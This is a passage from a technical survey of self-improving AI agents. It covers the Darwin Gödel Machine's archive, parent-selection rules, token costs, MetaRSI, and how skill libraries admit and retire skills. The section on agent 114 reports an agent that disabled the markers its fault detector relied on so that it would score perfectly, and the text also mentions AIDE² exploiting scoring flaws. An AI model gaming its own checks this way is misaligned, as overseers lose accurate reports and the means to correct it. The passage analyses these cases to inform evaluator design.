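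*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent, or it might confuse the agent in a project with a different setup. The effect depends on how a particular language model behaves, which nobody has axioms to describe. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) likewise describes a feasible Gödel machine as out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and these agents rely on tests rather than proofs.

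A system that requires proof before each rewrite will accept no harmful changes if its axioms are true, so it has little need to archive earlier versions as its stock of tools grows. A system that relies on tests will sometimes accept bad changes and reject good ones, so it needs a way to return to earlier versions.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program around it. The model's weights never change. The program gives the model a tool for running shell commands and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, the model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check each solution.

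Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Every agent has a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table applies the formula to an invented archive of four agents.

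| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 58% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 31% |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

A strong agent with nine children is about as likely to be chosen as a parent as a weak one with none. The formula excludes only agents with perfect scores.

Next, another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary software issue and edits its own code to produce a child. Since o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, a child could contain memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

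The child then attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140 to make its score more accurate.

Finally, DGM stores the child if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and discards it otherwise. The main experiment ran for 80 rounds, with one child per round. About half passed, so the archive grew by roughly 41 agents.

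### What the archive and the self-editing each added

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, and the first solved 20.0%. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, and compared DGM with three reduced versions of itself.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
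|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version that always edits its latest agent has no archive, so one bad change weakens everything after it. It hardly improved on the starting scores of 20% and 14%. The version that always edits the best agent can return to an earlier agent after a bad change, and this accounts for more than half of the archive's benefit on SWE-bench. The remaining 10 points come from editing weaker agents too. Always editing the best agent follows the approach of an earlier system, SICA, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the first fully self-referential coding agent.

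In the last version, agents change but the agent that edits them stays fixed, like a system that collects functions without improving `twice`. This version also produced a smaller share of working children, 32.5% compared with 51.3% in the full system. DGM's gains therefore seem to have made it better at producing further gains, as recursive self-improvement requires.

The comparison gives each version the same number of rounds but not the same budget. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000, while a run without either the archive or the self-editing cost about $10,000. Testing more working children also costs more. The experiment does not show how well the simpler versions would do with $22,000.

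The improvements carried over to some other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%. But the best Polyglot agent, which DGM had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the scores of the two Claude models by only slightly more than one percentage point each. A change can evidently be so specific to one model that it barely helps another.

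### How a weak agent can have strong descendants

Two agents in the line of descent that produced the best SWE-bench agent, those from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Each had a later descendant that outperformed all its predecessors. A system that stored only improvements would have discarded both.

One early change in this lineage made the agent retry, for up to three attempts in total, if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Another let the editor show a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file. Across its runs, DGM also found more precise ways to edit files and produced agents that made several attempts at a task, then used a language model to choose the best.

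A useful change can lower an agent's score. A new tool, for example, may help only after another change makes the agent use it properly. The score may also drop by chance. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each of 60 independent tasks would average 24, but results from 20 to 28 would be ordinary. The archive helps in both cases because it lets DGM modify a low-scoring agent again, whatever caused the low score.

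A low score may also reflect a poor version of a good idea. Agents 6 and 24 both came from attempts to let the editor change part of a file. Agent 6 kept the old editing command and added modes for whole files, lines and fragments of text, along with a check that blocked large changes. Agent 24 replaced the command with a simpler one that swaps one piece of text for another, but only if the original text appears exactly once. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, and many later agents built on agent 24.

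The editing command may not explain the whole gap between the two agents' scores, because agent 24 started from an editor that could already show a range of lines, whereas agent 6 started from the original editor. Still, a system that rejected partial editing because of agent 6's score would have missed one of the most productive changes of the run.

### The agent that got around its own check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to tackle a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the tool. For example, it might report that six tests had passed without having run any.

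The researchers had the agents' program add markers to its records whenever it actually used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points for avoiding this and for using tools properly.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had stopped its program from recording the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The detector therefore found nothing, but the underlying fault remained.

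Like H59 in EURISKO, agent 114 tampered with the evidence behind its score. That evidence came from a part of the program that agents could edit. Agent 114 did not change the score itself or the function that calculated it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when that code was visible. The archive recorded each change to the agents' code, so they could see exactly what agent 114 had done.

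### Why storing variants is cheap and testing them is not

An archived agent is a small amount of code, so storing it costs almost nothing, but testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, the first two stages of testing for all 80 children would have cost about $16,600, or three-quarters of the cost of the whole run. Testing on 60 Polyglot tasks cost only about $5, partly because those tests used a smaller model.

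A large archive can also slow the search. An operator in storage normally adds no options to the search, but every agent in DGM's archive can become a parent. Suppose the archive holds one agent that scores 50% and 40 that score 20%, all without children. The formula above gives the best agent a 21% chance of selection. With 400 weak agents instead of 40, its chance falls below 3%. DGM's runs were too short for this to matter much, but a system that ran for years would need to remove weak agents or choose parents differently.

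### How later systems choose parents

DGM assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this is often not the case, and proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform. It borrows the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from descendants it has already tested, and a new agent has no descendants yet.

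The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) counts the successes and failures of every agent in a clade. Suppose agent A solved 5 of its 10 tasks and its clade solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 3 of 10 and its clade solved 33 of 60. DGM would put more weight on A's own score, but HGM will usually choose B. HGM draws a random estimate of each clade's success rate and chooses the agent whose clade has the highest estimate. The estimates vary more for clades that have done fewer tasks, so HGM still occasionally chooses an agent from a clade with little evidence.

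HGM also limits how fast the archive grows. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, explain, it creates a new agent only if

(number of task attempts so far)^α ≥ number of agents

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Otherwise it uses the next attempt to learn more about an existing agent. If α is 0.5, the archive can hold about 10 agents after 100 attempts and about 100 after 10,000. The rule never deletes anything, but it stops the system from producing agents much faster than it can test them.

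Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine uses its archive as a source of evidence as well as parents. In DGM and HGM, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at a task the first agent failed. In the second case, the agent works out what the other did differently and adapts that to its own program, rather than copying the other's code.

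Their mathematical model shows why comparisons can help. If a task needs ten parts of the program to work and fails because one is faulty, any of the ten could be the cause. If a second task fails because of the same fault and shares only three of those parts, the fault must be in one of those three, so a random guess is right one time in three instead of one in ten. The gain disappears if the two failures have different causes.

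This method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. DGM scored 30.7% on the full benchmark, but it started from a much weaker point, so the two final scores are a poor basis for comparing the methods. However, Liu and colleagues found consistent gains over earlier methods on both Polyglot and SWE-bench.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) instead uses a judge to compare agents in pairs. The system ranks the agents by their wins and losses, then uses the ranking to choose parents. The paper also describes Group-Evolving Agents, which combine changes from different branches of the tree.

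People designed all these methods of choosing parents, as well as DGM's. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), DGM also relies on a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should change next. Hyperagents combine this procedure and the task-solving code in a single program that the agent can edit. This brings the system closer to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, because the procedure that proposes changes can improve too.

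### Merging instead of testing

Because tests are expensive, some researchers have tried to skip most of them. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, describes a system called ELITE. ELITE creates several children from the same parent, then reads their code to find changes that complement, repeat or contradict one another. It merges the compatible changes into one new agent without comparing the children's benchmark scores.

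| System | SWE-bench Pro score | Running time relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 3.2 |
| DGM | 86.7% | 8.8 |

ELITE scored about one percentage point lower than DGM and finished almost nine times as fast. HGM did better than DGM in a little over a third of the time, which suggests that choosing parents carefully can save a lot of testing. ELITE still checks that a merged agent is structurally sound and runs, but the researchers needed a benchmark to measure its quality. Structural checks alone would probably miss a silent fault like the one the merged `sort` caused in `smallest`.

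RRSI, another system that Huxiu covers, prunes the changes themselves. It limits how much one edit can alter and uses a critic to flag changes that seem aimed at a particular benchmark. A separate pruner removes changes that are too small, use too many resources or are no longer useful. Compared with the same kind of evolution without these limits, RRSI gained up to 6.0 percentage points on the tasks it practised on and up to 4.3 on others, and used about 30% fewer tokens.

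### The RSI tax

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens an agent spends on improving itself when it also has real work to do. This "tax" includes tokens spent on changes the agent later rejects. They ran six methods on a series of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks, each with two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The six did not include DGM, but two of them, Meta-Harness and RRSI, also rewrite the code around a fixed model. A third, EvoSkill, develops written skills.

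Their simplest learning method keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model rereads its failures and revises the note, and nobody tests whether the new version is better. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for DeepSeek on the command-line tasks, and the last two combine all four experiments.

| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) | Share of tax spent on verification | Share of tax on changes never used later |
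|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 | – | – |
| Single note | 78.7% | 215 | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 | 74.8% | 52.8% |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 | 78.1% | 37.9% |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 | 93.6% | 23.7% |

Verification means running old and new versions on completed tasks to decide which to keep. It accounted for between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the tax in the three token-heavy methods. The note did at least as well as all three in every experiment and used 65.6 to 71.0% fewer tokens on average, depending on the method. Compared with no learning, it solved a share of tasks 4.7 percentage points higher and used 3.6% more tokens.

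EvoSkill is an especially clear example of how much computation it can take to keep old versions. It kept at most three programs, but on the command-line tasks with DeepSeek it used 497 million tokens to retest them and only 182 million on the tasks themselves. The original EvoSkill tests new candidates on a fixed set of tasks. The version used here was adapted to a changing series, so it had to rescore its old programs each time the test tasks changed. Any archive whose evaluator changes would need the same retesting, because old scores would no longer be comparable with new ones.

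A high share of unused changes does not by itself show waste, because the tokens spent on a bad change count as unused even when a test correctly rejects it. The experiments also gave the systems little time to make up for the tokens they had used. After every 15 tasks in the software series, the agents lost everything they had learned.

A method that uses more tokens at first could save tokens overall if it ran for longer. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note. If it kept saving at that rate and stopped improving itself, it would make up for its extra token use after about 1,700 tasks. That is a lot for one user, but a company whose agents do thousands of tasks a day would get there within a day. The researchers used only one order of tasks and did not repeat the runs, so the exact ranking of the methods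 may not hold elsewhere. They also counted tokens, not money, and repeated input is often cheaper than new text.

### MetaRSI and its three operators

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaRSI-v1, a design that extends self-modification beyond an agent's code. The paper uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, to mean a procedure that improves one part of the system and can write only to that part.

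| Operator | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Data-RSI | Training records made from the system's own experience |
| Harness-RSI | The prompt, memory, built-in tools, skills and connected outside tools |
| Model-RSI | The model's weights and architecture |

All three are self-building operators because each takes the current system and its record of failures and produces a changed system. An agent above them decides the order in which they run and can rewrite how each one diagnoses failures and proposes changes. A second agent revises the first agent's decision rules. The order matters because each operator changes what the next one works with, and Tan and colleagues rule out one of the six possible orders.

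The design also allows pruning. A new skill or tool takes up space in the model's input every time the agent runs. MetaRSI can add a skill, collect examples of its successful use, train the model on them and then retire the skill. If the training works, the model keeps the ability and the input returns to its earlier size.

This avoids the usual choice between losing an operator and using resources to keep it, but it makes the system harder to inspect, because an ability is much harder to find in a model's weights than in a written skill. Training may also damage abilities the model already had, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. Archiving the written skill would at least preserve a readable copy that could be restored.

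The evaluator is separate from all three operators, so none of them can write to it. Tan and colleagues tested the system on programming and on science questions with fixed answers. The same model filled every role that required one, so none of the gains came from a stronger model acting as a teacher. This is a fair test of the mechanism, but only for subjects in which a computer can check the answers.

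### What a fixed evaluator secures and what it misses

A fixed evaluator makes different versions of an agent comparable. DGM's first agent scored 20% and its best scored 50% on the same benchmark. If the test had changed along with the agents, the higher score could have come from an easier test. Keeping the evaluator out of the agents' reach also prevents the simplest form of cheating, which is editing the score.

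Agent 114 shows that this is not enough, because the system may still control the evaluator's input. The records an evaluator relies on need the same protection as the evaluator itself. For DGM, that would have meant recording tool use outside the agent's program.

Hidden tests can also help reduce the risk that a system learns the test instead of the task. Huxiu describes AIDE², a research agent that improved its own code for eight days and used a hidden evaluation to decide which changes to keep. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which it exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this. The drop is encouraging, but a system that still exploits such flaws about a third of the time needs other safeguards too.

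Selecting the highest-scoring of many agents also tends to overstate its ability. Suppose 40 equally good agents each have a 40% chance of solving each of 60 independent tasks. The luckiest will typically solve about 32 tasks, or 53%. DGM reduces this effect by testing the leading SWE-bench agents on more tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that DGM had used for selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both.

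A test also measures only present performance unless its designers build in something more. HGM estimates an agent's potential from its descendants, but only from their coding scores. An agent that wrote clearer code or kept better records would score no higher in either system unless those qualities also helped it solve tasks.

Some subjects may have no automatic test. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets a machine can check, such as software tests or answer keys. Of the 55 self-improvement loops they counted across 22 subjects, 53 used software tests, exact answers, simulations or attempts to reproduce a known result. Models do about as well on exam-style questions in history and philosophy as they do in some subjects where self-improvement has worked. But experts have to judge the actual work in history and philosophy, so a loop cannot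 run thousands of cheap tests.

Even in subjects with good tests, a high score may not mean the system can do the job. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, each with one that tests knowledge and one that tests practical work in the same field. Scores on the practical benchmark were 35 to 83 percentage points lower. In most pairs, the two scores came from different systems, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

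A system could also improve its evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewer agent alongside its coding agent, and the reviewer gives an early assessment on each Polyglot task. The full Polyglot test still follows, so the reviewer can adapt to new kinds of mistakes while a fixed benchmark measures whether the coding agent has improved.

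## Skill libraries of language-model agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine archives whole agents, but many language-model agents store skills without changing their own program. A skill is a file of instructions, code or both. When a skill seems relevant to a task, the agent's software copies the file into the model's context, the text the model reads before it acts. The model's weights usually stay the same, so a skill helps only if the software finds it at the right time and the model follows it.

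*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces skill libraries to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote. Voyager's library had no size limit and no rule for retiring skills. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest public collection at about 100,000 skills. By 2026, researchers were publishing competing rules for deciding which skills to remove.

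### How a larger library can hurt

Suppose an agent checks a company's spreadsheets for payments made twice. One of its skills contains the rule that the company marks refunds with an R, so a refund of the same amount as a payment is not a duplicate. The software retrieves skills whose descriptions resemble the task, so if the library also holds ten older skills about duplicate payments, it may retrieve one of those instead. An old skill with the instruction to flag every repeated amount could make the agent less accurate than having no skill. No error message appears, so the extra mistakes look like ordinary failures on a hard task.

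Zhang and colleagues use the term "library drift" for when a skill library makes an agent perform worse than it would without skills. They tested a system called Ratchet on 100 Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. The system learned from 60 of them over 100 rounds and was tested on the other 40. Ratchet kept at most 50 skills active, retired those with poor records, and let the model decline a skill that did not seem to fit.

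| Version | Change in share of test problems solved | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 points | 50 |
| Limit of 100 skills | +31.7 points | 100 |
| No check for duplicate failure patterns | +37.4 points | 50 |
| No written guide to authoring skills | +18.7 points | 50 |
| Most similar skill always supplied | +7.7 points | 42 |
| Skills written but never supplied | +0.2 points | 42 |
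| Much harsher retirement | −1.9 points | 2 |

Without the option to decline a skill, the system supplied one on 98% of the test problems and lost three-quarters of the gain. Doubling the size limit barely changed the average, although individual runs with the larger limit gained from 17 to 44 points. Every version had a size limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether an unlimited library would have done worse.

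Some libraries can grow considerably without harm. In experiments by Tam and colleagues, agents with a library that only accumulated lessons did 2.1% better on average than agents with no library. With one model, that library grew to an average of 312 lessons per task.

The content of a library may matter more than its size. On the benchmark *SkillFlow* (2026), the strongest libraries usually had one or a few skills that the agent revised as new variants of a task appeared. Weaker libraries split the same knowledge among many narrow skills. When a skill was incorrect, the agent often kept reusing it and repeated the error in later tasks.

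### Admission

Suppose the agent in the example flags three refunds as duplicates, fails the task, and writes the refund skill in response. In *SkillMentor* (2026), the agent would then retry the same task with the new skill. The skill enters the library only if it improves the score by more than 0.5. This tests the skill directly, but a skill that just listed the correct answers for that spreadsheet would also pass.

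*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its library has one shared skill for all tasks and several expert skills, each for a family of related tasks. To test a new expert skill, the system runs each task the skill would serve several times with the existing library and several times with the new skill. It counts the extra successes with the new skill, as well as the tasks that succeeded in every run before but now fail in every run. It rejects a skill that causes too many of these failures. If the skill passes, the system tests it on a separate set of validation tasks.

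EvoMoSkill also compares the new skill's results with the existing library's past success rate, in case the library's results in the test were unlucky. Suppose the library usually solves a task in three runs out of four but solves it in only one during the test. A useless new skill that leaves the usual rate unchanged would be credited with three successes and appear to add two. Compared with the past rate, the gain is zero. A skill must show a sufficient gain in both comparisons to pass.

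Across five benchmarks, EvoMoSkill raised the average scores of five models by 14.9 to 23.8 percentage points compared with using no skills, and by 4.0 to 6.8 points compared with the best alternative. These gains come from the whole system, including the router that picks an expert skill for each task, so they don't show how much the admission test contributed.

*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) treats each new skill as a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. For the refund skill, the hypothesis might be that the agent fails because it lacks a definition of R, and that adding one will reduce false duplicates. If the test doesn't show the expected improvement, the model that manages the library has to decide whether the idea was wrong, the skill was badly written, or there were too few trials to tell. Any revised version counts as a new skill and needs a new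 test, so a skill can't stay in the library based on results from an earlier version.

### Measuring what one skill contributes

Once a skill is in use, its record depends on more than its quality. Ratchet scores each skill by

contribution = (successes − failures) ÷ trials

and retires it if the score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. A score of −0.10 corresponds to 45 successes in 100. The rule never compares this with the success rate the agent would have had without the skill. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 10% to 40% scores −0.20, so the system retires it. One that lowers success on easy tasks from 90% to 60% scores +0.20 and stays.

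The harsher version in the table judged skills after 20 trials and retired any with a score of zero or less. Zhang and colleagues attribute its result to the small number of trials. Chance does matter more with fewer trials: a skill with a true success rate of 60% has about a 24% chance of scoring zero or less in its first 20, but less than a 1% chance of scoring −0.10 or less in its first 100. But the harsher version also changed the threshold, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On problems this hard, a skill could help considerably and still fail half the time.

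*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "difficulty confounding" for the influence of easy and hard tasks. It also describes free-riding, in which a useless skill gains credit because the software often retrieves it alongside a useful one. This happens without the skill altering any records, as EURISKO's H59 did.

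TrackRL avoids both problems with a randomized experiment. It trains a small model by having it attempt each task several times and reinforcing the attempts that go better than average. For each attempt, the system randomly supplies or withholds each retrieved skill. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, four with the refund skill and four without. If three attempts with the skill succeed and one without it does, the skill's estimated benefit is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. The task is the same in both groups, and the other skills vary independently.

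TrackRL averages these comparisons over many tasks, with the weight

weight = (attempts with the skill × attempts without it) ÷ all attempts

An even split of eight attempts has a weight of 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2, and a split of seven to one has a weight of 0.875. Comparisons count for less as they age, because the model is changing. A new skill cannot be removed from the library until it has been through a minimum number of comparisons, however bad its first results are.

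Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The figures below are for the types of household scene the model had trained on.

| Version | Success with skills | Success without skills |
|---|---|---|
| TrackRL | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| Supplies or withholds all retrieved skills together | 61.7% | Close to 58.6% |
| Never removes a skill | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Same training with no library | – | 58.6% |

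Measuring skills one at a time produced most of the benefit when the model had skills available, while removing skills mattered more for its performance without them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that always has its skills may come to rely on them. The advantage was smaller with a better starting model, where the method scored 98.4% against 96.9% for the best competing method.

The randomized test works well in training, where the model attempts each task many times anyway. An agent doing real work usually attempts a task once, and withholding a useful skill at random would make some of that work worse.

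### Revision and merging

Revisions can spoil a skill that was good when it entered the library. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes three ways this happens. The agent may keep rewriting a general rule to suit the latest case. It may add so many small repairs that the skill becomes hard to use. In one spreadsheet experiment, a skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including rules about particular cells such as P6:Q6. The agent may also overwrite something useful, as when one edit fixed a real failure but weakened an earlier, more exact procedure for calculating bonuses.

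Rewriting can also remove what made a skill worth storing. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) followed skills through 30 rounds of rewriting by a model that got no feedback from tasks. It compared each original skill with ten that the model wrote by itself, to find out what the model already knew. The rewrites were more likely to lose content that the model would not have supplied. In the refund skill, the general advice about sorting by amount would probably survive, but the meaning of R, which is the only part the agent needs from the skill, would be at risk.

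Tam and colleagues measure how similar two lessons are by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The lessons can be merged if the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is at least 0.8. Merging reduces repetition, but they found that it could weaken the conditions under which a lesson applies. Suppose a second company uses R for "recurring". Its skill would read much like the first company's, and an agent using a merged skill might ignore every payment marked R.

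The same study also tested promoting lessons to standing rules that the model sees on every attempt. Promotion improved results by 3.0% on average, more than merging but less than deletion. A promoted lesson stays in force even if the solution has changed and the original reason for the lesson no longer applies.

Duplicates may be less of a problem if the agent writes skills consistently from the start. In Ratchet, a written guide to authoring skills added 14 points to the gain. The two versions that each lacked one of the duplicate checks did slightly better than the full system, but the differences were within the range of chance. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger libraries would need such checks.

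### When a skill leaves the library

The simplest rule deletes skills that go unused. Tam and colleagues' agent, running the open model gpt-oss-120b, finished a machine-learning task with an average of 31 lessons when lessons were deleted after five unused rounds, and 312 when nothing was deleted. The 312 lessons work out to about three new ones a round. If the agent wrote lessons at the same rate with deletion, about 15 of the 31 came from the last five rounds and were too new to delete.

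The effect of such a rule depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Sol picked a lesson in only about half of its attempts, so at most about three lessons could survive any five rounds by being picked. A lesson that mattered only once in 20 rounds would almost certainly disappear.

Nous Research uses a slower rule in its Hermes agent. The software marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and moves it to an archive folder after 30 days. Users can pin a skill to keep it active, and the software never archives a skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused. A skill that has never been used gets at least 14 days, on the grounds that zero uses is "absence of evidence". These exceptions address the dependency problem that `sort_up` and `smallest` illustrated. The software would still archive a skill for the annual accounts after a month without use, unless someone pinned it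 or scheduled a job that refers to it.

Other rules remove skills based on how well the agent performs with them. *SkillMentor* removes a skill if fewer than 5% of the tasks it was retrieved for succeed. TrackRL removes a skill as harmful only if its estimated benefit is negative even after a generous allowance for chance. It removed one skill at step 91 of training, with an estimated effect of −11 percentage points, and kept another throughout training, with an estimated benefit of 7 points after 310 comparisons.

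TrackRL also retires a skill when the skill brings no benefit and the model has learned to succeed reliably without it. It retired one skill at step 39, when the model's estimated success rate without that skill had reached 97%.

The second condition matters because a skill can bring no benefit for opposite reasons, as these invented figures show.

| State of the skill | Success with it | Success without it | Benefit | What to do |
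|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 90% | 20% | 70 points | Keep it |
| Already mastered by the model | 90% | 90% | 0 | Retire it for this model |
| Fails to help | 10% | 10% | 0 | Repair it |

Wang and colleagues compared a published rule for retiring skills with their own. The published rule retires any skill whose effect is smaller than 10 points in either direction. Theirs retires a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it. They classified skills using one task and applied the rules to another. The published rule removed 45% of the skills that fail to help, and theirs removed 14%.

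Removing a skill that fails to help does no immediate damage if the aim is only to shorten the model's context. But the system then treats the task as mastered, and nobody repairs the skill. A high score without the skill can also be misleading. Nearly half of such scores came from tasks on which no other model gained from the skill either, so those tasks may not have required it. Wang and colleagues therefore trust a high score only if the skill helps at least one other model. They also found that the verdicts differed between models, so a shared library needs a separate decision for each model.

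A skill can also fail without changing. If the accounting software renames the column that contains the R, the refund skill still reads well but no longer works. Updating the column name would be better than retiring the skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts a skill's assumptions, such as this column name, and tests them directly. The system raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, whereas simpler checks produced 40% false positives. With the best model, it caught 76% of known breakages.

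### Size limits and possible returns

Ratchet has a hard limit of 50 skills. When a new skill would exceed it, the system drops the skill with the lowest score, even if that skill has had far fewer than 100 trials. TrackRL has a soft limit. When the library is too large, it removes only skills that have had enough comparisons and show no benefit. If there are none, the library stays over the limit for a while. In the ALFWorld run, TrackRL removed most skills this way and few because they were harmful or mastered.

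According to Wang and colleagues, *SkillOps* (2026) has a different safeguard: it retires a low-utility skill only if a duplicate exists. Its checks follow fixed rules and use almost no language-model calls. As a complete agent, it solved 79.5% of ALFWorld tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative tested.

The systems also differ in what they do with a skill after it leaves.

| System | Reason for leaving | Protection | Afterwards |
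|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues' deletion rule | Five rounds without use | Five rounds | Removed from the live list |
| Hermes, from Nous Research | 30 days without use | Pinned skills and scheduled jobs | Archive folder |
| Ratchet, from Zhang and colleagues | Poor record, or lowest score when full | 100 trials, but not when full | Counted as retired |
| TrackRL, from Zhu and colleagues | Harmful, mastered, or no benefit when full | Minimum number of comparisons | Harmful skills blocked, mastered ones can return |
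| EvoMoSkill, from Feng and colleagues | Lasting fall below its success rate at admission | Some decline tolerated | Inactive draft |

EvoMoSkill's drafts come closest to an archive that the system can build on. The model that writes skills can revise a retired draft, which must then pass the admission tests again. The system also stores rejected versions with the reasons for rejection, so it is less likely to repeat a failed repair. If a skill keeps failing, the system has to wait before another attempt to repair it.

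In TrackRL, whether a removed skill can return depends on why it was removed. If the model forgets a skill it had mastered, its new failures can lead the system to write that skill again. The system also keeps a permanent list of harmful skills and rejects any candidate that resembles one. AERA's record of deleted models serves the same purpose. Such a list can also block a corrected skill, which often looks much like the faulty one. If the agent had first written that R means "recurring", the list might later block the version that says "refund".

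### When the judge passes failures

Most of these rules assume that the system can detect when a task has failed. Tests can show this for Python problems, but there may be no test for a written report, so many systems ask a language model to judge. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how the judge's mistakes affect skill retirement. They deliberately corrupted an exact automatic score, so they always knew the true result. Their main experiments used report writing, and they checked the findings on code generation.

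Errors in both directions did little harm to skill retirement. Errors that only marked failures as successes stopped retirement once they became common enough, and more data could not restore it. For example, Ratchet's rule retires skills whose success rate falls below 45%, but a skill with a true rate of 30% can stay in the library if enough of its failures are marked as successes.

| Judge | Recorded success rate | Result |
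|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30% | Retired |
| Wrong 20% of the time in both directions | 38% | Retired |
| Passes 20% of failures | 44% | Retired |
| Passes 30% of failures | 51% | Kept |

The skill avoids pruning if the judge counts more than about 21% of failures as successes. Running more trials only brings the recorded success rate closer to 51%. If the judge counts more than 45% of failures as successes, even a skill that never works can stay in the library.

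A failure to retire skills is easy to overlook because a library with a size limit still drops skills to make room. *The Blind Curator* separated these removals from true retirements and found that retirement failed on both kinds of task. Quality fell only where the judge's false passes also stopped the system from writing new skills. Ratchet, for example, writes a skill only after at least three failures with the same pattern, and it cannot find the pattern if the judge has passed those failures. Elsewhere quality held steady, so the overall scores did not show that retirement had failed.

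Judges do tend to make this kind of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that a weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science questions, and 10.3% and 6.8% on medical ones. The false-positive figure for science is close to the limit in the example. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, and these mistakes made up two-thirds of all errors.

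A judge can also be consistently wrong. *EvoSpatial* (2026) audited the model that managed its library and found that it agreed with people in 85.3% of cases, accepted 8.0% of unsupported uses of a skill or helper program, and gave the same verdict again 91.3% of the time. Repeating a judgement can reveal random errors, but it won't expose a judge that regularly passes reports with refunds listed as duplicates.

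### What happens when a system optimizes against the judge

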